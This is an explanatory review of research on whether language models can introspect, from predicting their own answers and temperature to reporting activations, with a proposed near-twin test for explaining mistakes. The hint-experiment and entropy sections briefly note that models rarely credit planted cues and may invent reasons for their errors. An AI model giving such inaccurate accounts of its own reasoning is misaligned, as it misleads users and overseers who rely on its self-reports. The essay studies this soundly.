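*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict answers they had not yet given. In a typical question, the model saw the beginning of a sentence and had to predict the second character of its own completion. In another, it was asked whether its answer would be an even or odd number. It replied without a chain of thought. The researchers gave it the task itself in a separate conversation and checked whether the prediction was right.

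Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested them all on new sets of tasks. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment, described below.

| What was predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
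|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

If capability alone decided the outcome, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. More training would not have helped GPT-4o much, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

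Llama also became better at predicting how often it would give each of its possible answers, even though its training examples showed only the most likely answer to each question. Training on its own behaviour reduced the error in these predictions from 23.0 to 8.7, while training as an outsider reduced it only to 21.3. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the researchers had not retrained it to predict its own behaviour.

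The main objection is that a model could make such predictions just by starting to do the task. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism themselves and call it self-simulation. If a model is asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it could produce "Fuji" in one layer and pick out the "u" in a later one. This would explain why the models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since they cannot write a whole story in a single pass.

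Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but argue that it does not require the model to represent anything about its own states. Self-simulation also does not tell a user what caused an error. A model that simulates its answer to "How many Es are in 'seventeen'?" may correctly predict that it will say "three", but the simulation would not show why it says "three" or that "three" is wrong.

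The experiment in the last row of the table came closer to the causes of errors, because a user's doubt can push a model from a right answer to a wrong one. Llama learned to predict fairly well when this would happen to it, but GPT-4o predicted it slightly better. So the model's advantage over an observer disappeared when the task was to predict whether a particular piece of text would sway the model.

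### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this alone could help it predict its own behavior better than an observer can. Similarly, a woman who predicts her sister's restaurant order by thinking of what she would order herself will probably do better than a stranger, even though she has no access to her sister's mind. A fairer test would compare the model with an observer model that is almost identical to it.

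Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison with 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they calculated how strongly a model preferred one sentence to the other from the probabilities it assigned:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

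They also asked the model which sentence was better English, using eight different wordings, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model's answers draw on its own preferences, they should correlate more closely with its own direct preferences than with those of a very similar model. The most similar models were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

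The models showed no such advantage. Their answers correlated about as well with a very similar model's preferences as with their own, and the correlations with their own never exceeded 0.25. After Song and colleagues adjusted for how similar the models were, the answers agreed with the models' own preferences slightly less than expected. The models usually picked the correct sentence under both methods, so they had not misunderstood the task. A second experiment, in which they chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result. The result held even for sequences of random words, which have no correct continuation that different models could agree on.

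This result does not contradict Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves. But it raises a doubt about the earlier comparison, which used quite different models as observers. A model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's answers almost as well as Llama did. The same doubt applies to the missing tenth in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, since their replacement explanations came from another family of models.

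The study tested an ability that a model would need to identify a slip, though it did not examine why models make mistakes. A model can truthfully say that it wrote "contribuves" by accident only if it has some access to the fact that it gave "contributes" a far higher probability. The tested models' statements about which text was better revealed no special access to their own probabilities. The models date from 2024 and earlier, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

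### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Temperature seems a good test of self-knowledge because a developer sets it for each conversation, so a model cannot have learned the current value in training. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

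Comșa and Shanahan considered whether two reports by Google's Gemini models were introspective. In the first case, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. They rejected this claim as an imitation of human writers. In the second, a model wrote some text and correctly inferred from it whether its temperature setting was low or high. They accepted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the text, which in turn had affected the report.

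Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected with an analogy in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he learned about it the way anyone else in the room could. The paper proposed a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

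They then asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some did not specify. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A second experiment used only clearly low and clearly high temperatures, and the models' accuracy was no better than chance. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models that had read the same prompt and sentence.

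Temperature is harder for a model to detect than most internal facts, because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores. But it leaves a trace that an outside reader cannot easily see. If a model gives 97% to one token and 3% to another at a temperature of 1, the software would choose the less likely token about 15% of the time at a temperature of 2, and about 0.1% of the time at 0.5. Over 20 such choices in a sentence, that means three unlikely tokens on average at the high temperature and almost none at the low one. A model that could compare what it wrote with what it had predicted would detect the difference. The models' answers in this study seem to have been based only on how strange the sentence was.

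This result is a reason for caution about the "slip of the tongue" explanation. If models judge randomness by how odd a text looks, they will tend to call strange errors slips and overlook slips that look plausible. A model would probably call "contribuves" a slip but might not say the same of a wrong but ordinary number, even if the software had picked both despite their low probability.

### When the input already contains the answer

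Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking models about their activations directly. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and recorded the activations. They labelled each sentence according to where its activations fell along a certain direction. The model then saw some labelled sentences and had to predict the labels of new ones. It did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

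Singh and colleagues pointed out that a label calculated from a model's activations need not be private to the model. Half of the sentences described something wrong, such as telling the baby "I hated her", and the direction in the activations came from a classifier trained to separate right from wrong. A model could therefore predict the labels by judging the actions, without using information about its activations. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, which still produced a definite direction, but one unrelated to right and wrong. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

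Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between what a model has learned and what it reads. For example, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France might read that the capital is Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's activations supported each city, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model which group a new case belonged to. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the false claim or the rest of the prompt.

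| What was predicted | Llama 3 70B itself | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B itself | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the learned fact | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Strength of the false claim | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifier matched or beat the models in every case. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on a cue as simple as how often each name appears in text, since models recall facts about common names better. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each learned from 30 examples in its prompt, while the classifier could learn from up to 450. But it shows that much of the information was available without access to activations.

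A chatbot often explains a hallucination by saying that it was unsure of a fact. This may be accurate even if the chatbot based it only on how obscure the name in the question is, which any reader can judge. To find evidence that a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, a researcher would have to compare equally rare names, some of which the model knows better than others.

### A stricter definition and a test of control

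In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) include this requirement in their definition of strict privileged access. A model has such access to a quantity if an observer who knows only the model's input and output cannot reliably work the quantity out, but the model can, because its internal states encode it. Concept injection, the method used in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, creates such a quantity because it changes the activations without changing the prompt.

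Their experiment borrows from neurofeedback, in which a person learns to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. They told a model to maximise a score but required it to write the same sentence every time. After each reply, a classifier measured something in the model's activations, such as how positively they represented the sentence, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 100. They did not tell the model what the score measured. It had 50 turns to raise the score, which it could do only by changing its activations.

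The score rewarded positive activations in some sessions, negative ones in others, and was random in the rest. If the models had learned to control their activations, the activations would have moved in opposite directions under the first two scores. For neutral sentences at a middle layer, they became more positive under all three. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues found some statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent.

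Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could control their activations. But in their experiment, a model could write a new sentence each time, so it could produce "moral" activations by writing about something kind. When Aoki and colleagues removed this option, the apparent control mostly disappeared.

The experiment is only limited evidence about whether models can explain themselves, because a system can detect a state without being able to control it. Most people can tell when their heart is racing but cannot slow it down at will. The models also had to work out what the score meant from the numbers alone, and 50 turns may not be enough for that.

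### Training models to report on themselves

Ordinary training does not reward models for accurately describing their own workings, but developers who know the right answers could reward such descriptions directly.

In a 2025 study, Plunkett and colleagues gave models something definite to report, without at first training them to report it. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers trained the models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options, and the models could then describe these weights accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later used random weights in the same way for their fictional buyers of washing machines.

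These weights help cause the model's choices, so such experiments come closer to testing self-explanation than predicting a second character does. But the choices were not mistakes, and Plunkett and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored knowledge of the model's habits instead of monitoring at the time. A person who knows that she usually misspells "necessary" can explain her latest misspelling well without any memory of writing it.

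In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. In one task, they gave Qwen multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and checked whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict the outcome, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to do the same for comparison. In another task, they replaced some of Qwen's activations for a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the two models had to predict how Qwen's answer would change. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer changed and what the new answer was.

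| Change | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Of these studies, the hint experiment came closest to testing the causes of mistakes. The researchers chose the hinted option at random, so it was often wrong, and a model that followed a wrong hint made an error with a known cause. The trained copy had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half, which fits the evidence that models seldom attribute their answers to a planted cue.

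This experiment differs in two important ways from a user asking a chatbot about an error. The researchers told the model which text to consider, whereas a chatbot has to find the cause among everything in the conversation. The trained copy could also have succeeded by self-simulation, working out its answer with the hint and without it. Self-simulation would still be useful, because a model that could do it for any sentence in its context could test its own explanations without running an experiment, although it would miss causes outside the context.

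It is unclear why Qwen had such a large advantage here when Llama had none in predicting its response to "Are you sure?". Both tasks involve predicting whether a piece of text will sway the model. One possible reason is that the outsider predicting Llama's behavior was GPT-4o, a stronger model, while the outsider predicting Qwen's was about the same size as Qwen.

Li and colleagues' remaining task suggests that a close relative of a model may describe its features as well as the model itself does. Models had to describe what kind of text activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features. Two close relatives, Llama 3 8B and the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1, and the less closely related Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Similarity to the target helped, but Llama 3.1 8B had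 no further advantage in describing its own features. The hint experiment did not compare Qwen with a close relative, so the advantage found there might also come from resemblance.

The copy in these experiments was also not quite explaining itself, because it learned to predict the original Qwen's answers while training changed its own weights.

### Training on the current state of the model

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, October 2026) addresses this last problem. Proprioception is the sense that lets people know where their arms are with their eyes closed. Geiping argues that it is a better analogy for self-reports than introspection because an observer can check it. He trained models to answer questions about their internal states and took the correct answers from the same computation that produced those states, so the correct answers stayed up to date as training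 changed the models.

Geiping's main example concerns models whose layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a part of the layer called the router picks a few experts to process it. Geiping asked the model, for example, which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the token "cat". One of the models he tested has 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would almost always be wrong. During training, he gave less weight to answers that the model could have given from the token alone, which encouraged it to use its activations.

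The models learned to answer many of these questions in ordinary conversation, including questions about earlier tokens in their own replies. They did not learn to answer some others, such as what share of the work the leading expert had received. Geiping also tested whether the reports followed the actual choice of expert. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one the router picks, even though the text stays the same. The models usually named one of the two tied experts, but they could only guess which one the router had picked. When Geiping artificially changed the router's choice, the better-trained models still did better than chance, except when he substituted a completely random expert.

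For errors, the most relevant questions were about the model's predictions. Geiping trained models to report the probability they had given to the token that came next, and the entropy of their prediction, which measures how spread out it was:

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

The entropies below use the invented figures from earlier examples and treat "everything else" as a single token. A model that gives "two" 55%, "one" 40% and everything else 5% has an entropy of about 1.2 bits, so it did not strongly favor one answer. A model that gives "tes" 98.5% when completing "contributes" has an entropy of about 0.13 bits. If it then reported a low entropy and a tiny probability for "ves", a user would have good reason to believe that the misspelling was a slip. If a model reported a high entropy for the miscount, the user would know that another attempt might well give a different answer.

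Neither number would explain why the model was undecided, so this task is easier than naming the cause of a mistake. Geiping also found that training left honesty and truthfulness broadly unchanged. A model that can report its entropy when asked may therefore still invent a reason when a user asks why it was wrong.

### What a direct test would look like

No study described here tests whether a model explains its own naturally occurring mistakes better than a nearly identical model does. The most informative test would use errors that look the same in the transcript but have different causes.

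Suppose researchers train two copies of a model to miscount letters. One copy learns to add 1 to the count when the word names a fruit, and the other when the word contains a double letter. The training examples contain only the wrong counts, not the rules. Both copies will then say that "strawberry" has four Rs. The researchers show each copy its answer and ask which feature led to the error. An outsider who sees only the transcript cannot do better than chance, because the two transcripts are identical.

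Both copies might name the right feature by luck, which would happen a quarter of the time if they were guessing. Asking the same copies about more words would not help much, because a copy that happened to favour one explanation would probably repeat it. The researchers would need many pairs of copies, each with a different pair of rules.

Success would show that models can know what mistakes they tend to make, much as they can learn to report their preferences. To test whether a model can explain a single error, the researchers would have to train both rules into the same copy, collect words that trigger both, such as "cherry" and "apple", and then weaken each rule in turn. If weakening the fruit rule corrected the count for "cherry" and weakening the double-letter rule corrected it for "apple", the two errors would have different causes in the same model. The outside observer would be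 a near twin trained on the same examples and given the same transcripts. The model would have privileged access to the causes of its mistakes if it matched the errors to the rules more accurately than its twin did.
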